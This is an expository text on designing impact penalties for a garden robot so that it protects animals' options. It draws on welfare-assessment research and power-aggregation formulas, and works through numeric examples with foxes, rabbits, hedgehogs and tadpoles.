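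Other evidence is mixed. If mink need to swim, those without swimming water should show more stereotypic behaviour, such as pacing. Two of the studies that Nielsen and colleagues describe found no difference, but in another, mink with a pool spent 10% of their active time on such behaviour, compared with 29% for mink without one. Individual mink also vary greatly. Over 24 hours, 11 females swam between 0 and 177 times each, so an average weight for the species could be badly wrong for a particular mink.

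Cortisol is ambiguous too. After the mink lost the pool, those with the largest rises in cortisol also tended to have the largest increases in activity, so exertion may explain part of the rise in cortisol.

Nielsen and colleagues conclude that mink are highly motivated to reach open water, but that it is unclear whether they need to swim or use the water mainly as somewhere to explore. The difference matters to a designer because a shallow stream would let mink explore but not swim. Kornum, Röcklinsberg and Gjerris (2017), in *The concept of behavioural needs in contemporary fur science*, argue that choosing which kind of research to rely on is a value judgement. They think a lack of swimming opportunities is a welfare problem for farmed mink.

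In another study in the review, mink that grew up with a bowl of water and then lost it for four months showed more stereotypic behaviour than mink that had never had one. An impact penalty usually concerns a robot that takes something away, whereas most of the dispute is about whether farmers should provide water. Experiments in which animals lose a resource are therefore more relevant to an impact penalty than comparisons between animals with and without the resource.

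### When experts disagree about weights

Nobody has run demand tests for most needs of most species, so the weights will often come from expert judgement. For each species they assessed, Nielsen and colleagues had experts score 33 possible welfare problems by severity, duration and frequency, then kept the five or six with the highest scores.

Such scores give a designer a starting point, but other welfare scientists doubt that anyone can justify exact weights. Mellor and colleagues hold that nobody can determine the relative impacts of different feelings, which rules out a single measure of quality of life. In *Introducing the Mellorater*, a paper about a welfare-monitoring app, Wilkins, McGreevy and colleagues (2024) add that the relative impact of the domains probably differs between species. Their app highlights problem areas instead of calculating a total.

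Disagreement about the weights matters more for some decisions than for others. With only nest, water and food on the list, the northern fence causes a loss equal to the weight on food and the southern fence causes none. Experts who all give food some weight will agree that the northern fence is worse, even if their weights differ. But they may disagree on whether the robot should build it for 3 points. At λ = 10, the robot builds the northern fence if the weight on food is 0.2 but not if it is 0.4.

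Weights can have unintended effects even when everyone has agreed on them. *Using Expert Elicitation to Abridge the Welfare Quality® Protocol* reports that the availability and cleanliness of water predict 88% of the overall ratings for dairy cattle, while lameness and mortality have a negligible effect. This unintended result apparently comes from the complicated way the protocol combines its scores. A designer should therefore test a penalty on cases with obvious answers, such as a lame cow with clean water, before trusting it on harder ones.

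### How an average hides a missing need

With the northern fence in place, the hedgehog's average capability is 2/3, which understates the harm to an animal that may starve. A longer list makes this problem worse because each need counts for less. If the designer adds nine real needs to the original three and weights all twelve equally, losing the food lowers the average by only 1/12. At λ = 10, the penalty falls from 3.33 points to 0.83, which is too low to stop the robot from building the fence.

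Welfare scientists know this problem well. *The Welfare Aggregation and Guidance (WAG) Tool* describes how good scores can compensate for poor ones, so that an animal with some very good and some very bad scores looks the same as one with average scores throughout. Counting each need's losses separately stops gains from cancelling them out, but it doesn't prevent dilution.

The penalty could instead judge the animal by its worst need. *A Ten-Stage Protocol for Assessing the Welfare of Individual Non-Captive Wild Animals* (Harvey, Beausoleil and colleagues, 2020) usually sets an animal's overall grade for harm at the worst of its grades in the first four domains. This prevents dilution, but once the hedgehog has lost its food, its worst capability is already 0, so under a stepwise penalty the robot could fence off the water as well without further penalty.

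*Assessing Animal Welfare Risk in Fibre-Producing Animals* uses a compromise called a Choquet integral, which pulls the average down when some scores are poor. A simple version takes half the average and half the worst score:

| Situation | Average | Worst need | Half and half |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food fenced off | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Food and water fenced off | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

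Under the compromise, losing the food lowers the score by 0.67, twice as much as with the average, and losing the water afterwards still lowers it by 0.17. But the hedgehog needs the water just as much after losing its food, so giving the second loss even this much less weight is hard to defend.

For vital needs, it is probably better not to combine the scores. The designer can give food a separate penalty weight, say 100 points for losing it completely, and do the same for water. The penalty for losing food then doesn't depend on the length of the list. The designer also has to state how many points a hedgehog's food is worth, which was hidden in the average.

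### Adapting the lists to apes and wild horses

People made these lists to assess animals' welfare, mostly in captivity. *How Useful Are Existing Protocols in the Quick Assessment of the Welfare*, a study of semi-feral horses, notes that most horse protocols come from work with routinely handled horses in controlled surroundings. A garden robot's penalty, by contrast, concerns a free-living animal that nobody handles.

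Harvey and colleagues tried to adapt the Five Domains Model to free-roaming horses. Their protocol requires assessors to learn what is normal for the species, find a way to recognise individuals, select signs they can observe and check that those signs indicate what the animal feels. It separates signs in the animal itself from signs of risk in its surroundings. A pasture full of fireweed, which can poison horses, is a reason to look for sick horses, but it doesn't show that any horse is sick.

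An animal's current welfare grade is based only on signs in the animal itself. The robot has to decide before any such signs appear, so it must rely on changes in the animal's surroundings, the kind of evidence assessors trust least.

Harvey and colleagues also attach a confidence score to each grade. A single photograph can justify high confidence that something is badly wrong with an emaciated horse, but little confidence that a healthy-looking one is well. A robot that has seen a hedgehog look healthy once should likewise have little confidence that the hedgehog is well.

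*Developing and validating a holistic welfare assessment tool for zoo-housed great apes* (Neufuss, Pullen and colleagues, 2026) compared what seven zoos in the UK and Ireland provide for chimpanzees with research on how chimpanzees live in the wild. All seven provided nesting material, so a simple checklist would count that need as met. But the materials included old clothes, duvets and paper, and Neufuss and colleagues judged that only leafy branches might let chimpanzees bend and weave a nest as they do in trees. An AI with the goal "has nesting material" could replace the branches with duvets without penalty, whereas the goal "can build a nest" would prevent that.

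Their survey also shows why an assessment of capabilities should include bad days. At some zoos, weather and husbandry routines could cut the space available to each chimpanzee by more than 90%. A calculation based on a dry summer afternoon would leave out this loss.

Even for chimpanzees, important data are missing. Neufuss and colleagues found no study that measured how welfare depends on the height of an enclosure, and they acknowledge that their thresholds for how complex it should be are somewhat subjective. Much less is known about some other species. Nielsen and colleagues call the evidence on the behavioural needs of raccoon dogs and chinchillas "extremely limited", although people have farmed both for their fur.

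A designer can allow for this by reserving more weight for unlisted goals when the list is poorly supported. If ε rises from ¼ to ½ in the hedgehog example, the loss from the southern fence doubles to 0.15, while the loss from the northern fence barely changes, at 0.32. The robot then builds neither fence once λ exceeds 19.5, instead of 39. At ε = 1 the list has no influence and the two fences count equally again. Raising ε therefore helps protect needs that nobody has discovered, but it makes harms harder to tell apart.

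## Adding up options across predators, prey and populations

Some animals in a garden eat others, so a change that gives one animal more options can take options from another. The designer therefore needs a rule for combining the animals' scores, and that rule must also handle births and deaths. Researchers wrote the rules discussed here for humans or simulated agents, so applying them to animals is an extension.

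### A gap in the hedge

A fox lives on one side of a hedge and a rabbit on the other. Each can go to four places, which gives it 2 bits. The robot can earn 3 points by cutting a gap in the hedge. The fox could then reach eight places, or 3 bits. The rabbit would avoid the two places nearest the gap, leaving it two, or 1 bit.

The rabbit's figure depends on a behavioural model in which the rabbit avoids danger. Maximal empowerment would also count the risky places. If the fox always caught the rabbit there, the rabbit would have three possible outcomes (two safe places and death), or 1.58 bits.

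The sum is 4 bits before and after, so a penalty on changes in the sum is zero at any λ. Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise summed empowerment, and that objective would likewise score a hedge with a gap the same as one without.

The designer could instead penalise each animal's loss separately. The rabbit loses 1 bit, so any λ above 3 stops the robot from cutting the gap. But if the gap is already there and the robot can earn 3 points by closing it, the fox would lose 1 bit, and the same λ would stop the robot. Penalising every loss protects whatever arrangement the robot finds, regardless of how much each animal has left.

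### A formula that protects the least powerful

Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power of a population into one figure:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all individuals, and I is each one's individual power. Here ξ is a positive number that sets how strongly the formula protects those with the least power, unlike in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' theorem, where it stood for a path.

With ξ = 1, the fox and the rabbit each contribute 2⁻² = ¼ before the robot cuts the gap, so the sum is ½ and P is 1. Afterwards the fox contributes ⅛ and the rabbit ½, so P falls to 0.68. Penalizing this fall stops the robot from cutting the gap once λ exceeds about 9.3.

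The formula follows from a list of conditions. The most important are:

- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which individual has which amount of power.
- *Independence*: individuals whose power is the same in two situations don't affect which situation ranks higher.
- *Disempowerment focus*: adding somebody with unlimited power changes nothing.
- *Delay invariance*: multiplying everybody's capabilities by the same factor doesn't change how situations rank.
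- *Inequality aversion*: moving power from a more powerful individual to a less powerful one raises P, as long as they don't swap ranks.

Under independence, each individual adds a separate term to a sum. Delay invariance allows only a few shapes for that term, and inequality aversion narrows them to the one that flattens out as power grows. Disempowerment focus makes the term approach zero for an individual with unlimited power. A further condition, about combining separate situations that one individual faces, introduces the logarithm.

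Heitzig and Potham prove that if everybody has 1 bit and one person loses it, no gain to k others can make up for the loss when k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This limit is one other person at ξ = 1, three at ξ = 2 and seven at ξ = 3. The same limit holds when everybody starts at any other shared level and one loses a bit, so at ξ = 1 no gain to a single fox could make up for the rabbit's loss.

The gains of three foxes can outweigh the loss of one rabbit. Suppose all four animals start with 2 bits each, and the gap raises every fox to 3 bits while the rabbit falls to 1. At ξ = 1, P rises from 0 to 0.19, but at ξ = 2, P falls from 2 to 1.75. A designer who wants to protect a lone rabbit therefore has to consider the number of foxes when choosing ξ.

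Heitzig and Potham grant that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appeal to minimal individual rights. In an earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), they explain that they don't want a robot to concentrate power in the hands of a few. That worry is about human politics, and it applies less well to animals than the idea that losing two places matters more to a rabbit with four than to a fox with eight.

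### Looking only at the worst-off

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues offer a simpler rule, inspired by the philosopher John Rawls, that considers only the individual who would be worst off. Their acting agent receives an extra reward proportional to

min αᵢ · E[Vᵢ(s′)]

Vᵢ(s′) is the value of the final state to individual i, E averages over the agent's guesses about that individual's goals, and αᵢ is a caring coefficient that can differ between individuals. If bits replace values and every αᵢ is 1, the gap lowers the minimum from 2 to 1, however many foxes benefit. But once the rabbit has 1 bit, the robot could reduce the fox from 3 bits to 1 without lowering the minimum further.

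The effect of the caring coefficients also depends on whether the measure they multiply is positive or negative. In the grid experiments, each step subtracts a point, so values are often negative, and a larger αᵢ makes an individual's score more likely to be the minimum. Empowerment is never negative, so a larger αᵢ makes the score less likely to be the minimum. If the fox has 3 bits and the rabbit has 1, a coefficient of 4 raises the rabbit's score to 4, and the rule then protects the fox.

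In one of their examples, several agents enter a grid at different points, play with a doll and leave it for the next, and where an agent leaves the doll depends on the rule it follows. An agent that maximised the others' expected value left the doll close to most of them. One that considered the worst case put it where the furthest agent's walk was as short as possible. One that counted only losses left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one agent. A robot that moves a garden's only water bowl has to choose between the same three rules.

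### Births and deaths

The table starts with the fox and the rabbit at 2 bits each and compares four ways to combine their scores.

| Situation | Total | Average | Worst-off | P (ξ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox and rabbit have 2 bits each | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Robot cuts the gap | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.68 |
| A third animal arrives with 2 bits | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.42 |
| Rabbit dies and the designer drops it from the count | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
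| Rabbit dies and the designer keeps it in at 0 bits | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.32 |

In the last column, a birth lowers P by more than the gap does, even though no animal has lost anything. A robot that put up a nest box would incur a penalty for every chick that hatched because of it. Leaving the dead rabbit out of the calculation raises P to 2. If the robot cuts the gap and the fox then eats the rabbit, only a fox with 3 bits remains, so P is 3 and the penalty for the gap disappears.

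These results follow from disempowerment focus, which counts a missing individual as having unlimited power. Heitzig and Potham expect their approach to run into problems of population ethics when it covers very large groups, but these problems already arise with a single chick in a garden.

One remedy is again to use a fixed list of the animals in the baseline and count the dead at 0 bits. Births then add no penalty, and the rabbit's death lowers P by 1.32. The designer has to update the list regularly to include the young. Even then, the robot can prevent births without penalty unless breeding is among the adults' options.

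A fixed list fails over longer periods, because almost anything the robot does affects which animals come into existence. Sebo (2022), in *Saving Animals, Saving Ourselves*, calls this the "swan identity problem". Polluting a lake gives future swans worse lives, but it also changes when swans mate and therefore which individuals hatch, so no particular swan is worse off than it would otherwise have been.

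Suppose 100 swans with 2 bits of empowerment each would hatch at a clean lake, and 100 different swans with 1 bit each hatch at the polluted one.

| Which swans the designer compares | Measured loss |
|---|---|
| Only swans that exist in both cases | 0 bits |
| Every swan from the clean lake, with those that never hatch at 0 bits | 200 bits |
| Each swan with a counterpart at the other lake | 100 bits |

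The first method ignores the pollution, and the second treats it as the death of every swan. Pairing counterparts, one of the solutions Sebo describes, gives a more sensible answer. It works less well if only 80 swans hatch at the polluted lake, because the designer must then decide how to count the 20 missing ones. Sebo adds that it is unclear when animals of different species could be counterparts.

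Another solution is to compare populations by their average or total options, regardless of which animals are in them. The average doesn't change when an animal with average options is born, but it rises when one with few options dies. The designer could also divide the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula by the number of animals. That removes the penalty for the third animal in the table, but it violates disempowerment focus and still rewards the death of a rabbit with 1 bit.

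Totals have the opposite problem, because they increase with every birth. A robot could make up for killing a fox that has 12 bits of empowerment by breeding a dozen beetles that have 1 bit each. The philosopher Derek Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for the idea that a huge population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, much happier one. Sebo calls the insect version the "rebugnant conclusion", but argues that human bias may make it seem less plausible than it is.

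A separate total for each species stops gains for beetles from offsetting losses for foxes, but it still lets gains for some rabbits offset the loss of others. If 100 rabbits have 2 bits each, the robot could kill ten of them without penalty as long as the other 90 rose to 2.23 bits each.

### Two hedgehogs and one feeding bed

Animals of the same species can also compete. Suppose two hedgehogs share a garden where the feeding bed holds enough food for one. Both can always reach their nests, and each gets the food half the time. The robot could instead put the food where only the first hedgehog can reach it.

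Each hedgehog has two goals, nest and food. The table uses individual power with ζ = 2, which favours reliable goals, and ignores delays.

| | First hedgehog | Second hedgehog | P, ξ = 1 | P, ξ = 2 | P, ξ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each eats half the time | 0.32 bits | 0.32 bits | −0.68 | −0.36 | −0.03 |
| The first always eats | 1 bit | 0 bits | −0.58 | −0.32 | −0.17 |

At ξ = 1 and ξ = 2, P is higher when one hedgehog gets all the food. The preference for reliability outweighs the aversion to inequality, so a penalty based on P would let the robot starve the second hedgehog. Heitzig and Potham say that their robot would generally split resources equally, but might not if power rises too steeply with somebody's share, as it does here. A penalty on each animal's own loss would count the 0.32 bits that the second hedgehog loses.

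The robot could also let the hedgehogs take turns. P would then be −0.58 on both nights at ξ = 1, the same as if one hedgehog ate every night, because Heitzig and Potham's main formula combines individuals at each moment before it combines moments. In an appendix they describe the reverse order, which first calculates each individual's power over its lifetime. Over two nights, with ξ = 2 and the formula's other parameters set to 1, this order gives −2.17 for taking turns and −2.32 for always feeding the same hedgehog. The reverse order seems better for animals that share food, since missing one meal is much less serious than missing all of them.

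Adding up the hedgehogs' options can also count the same food twice. Either hedgehog could choose between nest and food if the other stayed away, so each appears to have 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits. But they can't both eat, so there are only three possible arrangements, or 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could instead measure a group's power by the goals its members can reach together.

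### A thousand tadpoles

Now suppose the garden has a pond with 1,000 tadpoles, each with 1 bit, and two will survive to become adult frogs with 4 bits each. These figures are invented, but many species have far more young than reach adulthood.

At ξ = 1, the tadpoles contribute 500 to the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula, while the fox and the rabbit together contribute ½. Cutting the gap in the hedge still raises the sum by ⅛, but P falls by 0.0004 instead of 0.32. λ would have to be over 8,000 to stop the robot from cutting the gap for 3 points.

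The gap still lowers P, so this doesn't violate the independence condition, which concerns only how situations rank. But an impact penalty is weighed against the robot's task reward, so the size of the fall matters, and the logarithm shrinks the fall when many other animals have little power. The designer can avoid this by penalising increases in the sum without the logarithm. Heitzig and Potham point out that a transformed version of P can serve as a reward, and in the simplest case that version is minus this sum. The penalty for the gap is then λ/8 with or without tadpoles.

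The total loss also depends on the horizon. If the robot drains the pond and kills every tadpole, the loss over the next minute is 1,000 bits. After a year, the loss is 8 bits, because the pond would otherwise have held two adult frogs by then. If the robot removes only half the tadpoles and the pond has food for just two frogs, the loss is 500 bits over a minute and may be nothing after a year. Lengthening the horizon therefore changes the total from a sum of each tadpole's losses to mostly a measure of the frog population.

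It is also unclear whether a robot should want more tadpoles to exist. Sebo recounts a 1995 argument by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng that nature contains more suffering than happiness, mainly because so many animals die soon after birth. In 2019, Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the argument's mathematics and concluded that the mathematics didn't settle the question. Some philosophers think the duty to avoid creating bad lives is stronger than the duty to create good ones. An options penalty can't resolve this, because a tadpole's bit doesn't show whether it suffers or how long it will live.

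### A beetle's bit and a fox's bit

The number of bits an animal gets depends on how the designer models it, so bits are not automatically a common unit for all animals. Suppose a fox can move 60 metres in a minute and a beetle 2 metres. If the designer divides the ground into one-metre cells, the fox can reach 7,321 cells and the beetle 13, or 12.84 and 3.70 bits. If the designer instead scales the cells to each animal's size, so that both can take 60 steps, both get 12.84 bits.

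The choice of cell size strongly affects which animals get protection. With one-metre cells and ξ = 1, halving the beetle's options raises the sum in Heitzig and Potham's formula by 563 times as much as halving the fox's. With cells sized to suit each animal, the increases are equal. We can't tell from either version whether losing half its options is worse for a fox or for a beetle.

Capabilities seem easier to compare, because each is a probability between 0 and 1. Heitzig and Potham chose them partly to avoid "utility monsters", individuals whose utilities are so large that they outweigh everyone else's. But someone still has to decide how many goals to list for each animal, and a beetle with ten goals can never reach the maximum score of a fox with a hundred.

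The designer therefore needs a further rule. One possibility is to express each animal's options as a share of the most its species could have. Sebo's example of two policies shows what this changes:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1,000 with small brains | 100 with large brains |
| Happiness each | 800 units out of a possible 1,000 | 6,000 units out of a possible 10,000 |
| Total | 800,000 units | 600,000 units |
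| Average | 800 units | 6,000 units |
| Share of the possible maximum | 80% | 60% |

Policy A is better by the total and the share, and policy B is better by the average. With shares, a beetle losing half its options also counts as much as a fox losing half of its options.

Another possibility is to weight each species by how much its members can benefit or suffer. Sebo discusses the number of neurons as a rough proxy but expects any usable measure to be more complicated. Sebo also sets out two ways to handle doubt about whether an animal feels anything. If there is a 20% chance that an animal can suffer 20 units, we count all 20 under a precautionary principle and 4 under an expected value principle. Sebo puts the chance that ants are sentient at 1% or more. If a sentient ant counted as much as a fox, a colony of 10,000 ants would have an expected weight of at least 100 foxes.

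People who reject that conclusion could compare losses only within groups of similar animals and give one group priority over another. A robot following such a rule might crush any number of beetles to spare a fox a tiny loss. Sebo thinks every view on adding up harms has some implausible implications, so we should look for the least implausible one.

### Should a robot leave predation alone?

In *AI Ethics and Value Alignment for Nonhuman Animals*, Ziesche describes combining animals' values as a separate problem from identifying them. Even if an AI system knew exactly what every animal wanted, predators would still want to eat prey. Ziesche notes that animals' preferences mostly concern themselves and their kin, so they don't include a shared view of how to settle this conflict.

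People who would leave predation alone often point to the risk of unintended ecological effects. If a robot keeps foxes away from rabbits, the rabbits may multiply, eat the vegetation and starve. Another argument concerns responsibility. Sebo imagines a fawn that has fallen through the cover of someone's swimming pool, and another drowning in a pond in the woods. Some people think the pool's owner must rescue the first fawn because building the pool put it in danger, but has no such duty to the second. On this view, a robot shouldn't cut the gap, but it needn't close one that was always there.

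Others think we should save both fawns if we can do so easily, and some extend this to predation. Ziesche quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who argues that cancer and malaria are natural too, yet we rightly resist them. The philosopher David Pearce proposes using technology such as genetic engineering to abolish suffering in animals as well as humans. Ziesche suggests that AI systems might eventually help with such projects, and points out that an AI that only respected animals' rights would leave much of their present suffering in place.

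The fox has interests too, and a rule that favours the least powerful can harm them. Suppose a fox has 3 bits and three rabbits have 1 bit each. The robot shuts the fox out, so the rabbits rise to 3 bits each and the fox starves. At ξ = 1, P rises from −0.70 to −0.46, even if the dead fox is still counted at 0 bits. With two rabbits instead of three, P would fall. A loss-only penalty on P would therefore permit starving the fox for the sake of three rabbits but not for two. A penalty on individual losses would count the fox's loss of 3 bits in both cases.

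Ziesche also warns that an AI system might end animal suffering by painlessly killing all the animals, and proposes giving weight to self-preservation to prevent this. Heitzig and Potham's formula carries the same danger if the designer leaves dead animals out of the count, because once every animal is dead the sum is 0 and P is infinite.

A third group values populations, species or ecosystems above individual animals. According to Ziesche, international agreements such as the Convention on Biological Diversity focus on preventing extinction rather than on animals' welfare. A penalty based on this view could use the probability that a population survives. Suppose four foxes on an island threaten the last 20 birds of a rare species, and killing the foxes would raise the birds' chance of surviving 50 years from 30% to 90%. If foxes are common elsewhere, killing these four would add nothing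 to the penalty, whereas a penalty on individual losses would include everything the four could have done.

Sebo thinks species and ecosystems have great value, and that we may sometimes have to sacrifice individuals for them and sometimes sacrifice them for individuals. But Sebo wants conservationists to give individual animals much more priority than they usually do, and favours a presumption against invasive or lethal methods. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, suggests that alignment may eventually need an ethical framework for trade-offs among several species. Ziesche likewise leaves open how to combine the values of humans and all other animals.

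Designers can avoid some of these conflicts by giving the robot better options. A hole just large enough for a rabbit would let the rabbit use both sides of the hedge without reducing the options of a fox too big to fit through.

### What comparing with inaction settles

With an inaction baseline, the robot doesn't have to judge predation in general. If the fox catches a vole it would have caught anyway, the vole's death appears in both the outcome and the baseline, so the penalty is zero. The same goes for the tadpoles that die every spring. In this respect the penalty resembles the view that the pool's owner must rescue only the first fawn.

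Heitzig and Potham consider a different standard, which permits an action only if the population's long-term power is expected to be at least what it would be if everyone kept their present power. They warn that forbidding any fall in power may make the robot's problem impossible to solve. This would often happen in a garden, since even doing nothing in autumn fails the standard if half the rabbits die each winter.

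The inaction baseline provides no way to weigh the rabbit's loss against the fox's gain when the robot itself cuts the gap. It also includes the effects of what people would do anyway and what they have already done. If the gardener would cut the gap the next day, a comparison made a week later shows no difference between the robot's cutting it and doing nothing. If people's rubbish has attracted ten extra foxes, those foxes are part of the baseline. Sebo argues that human activity now affects so much of the planet that it is hard to distinguish natural harm from harm caused by people.

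The result also depends on which inaction baseline the designer uses. Under a stepwise baseline, a robot that dug the pool yesterday can leave a fawn to drown in it today without penalty. If the comparison starts before the digging, the fawn's death counts in full toward the penalty.

A gardener who wants to protect rabbits may ask the robot to close an old gap. With a penalty on individual losses and λ at 4, the fox's loss of one bit subtracts 4 points from the robot's score, so the robot refuses if the job earns 3 points and agrees if the job earns 5. By setting the reward, the gardener decides whether the rabbits' safety is worth the fox's loss.
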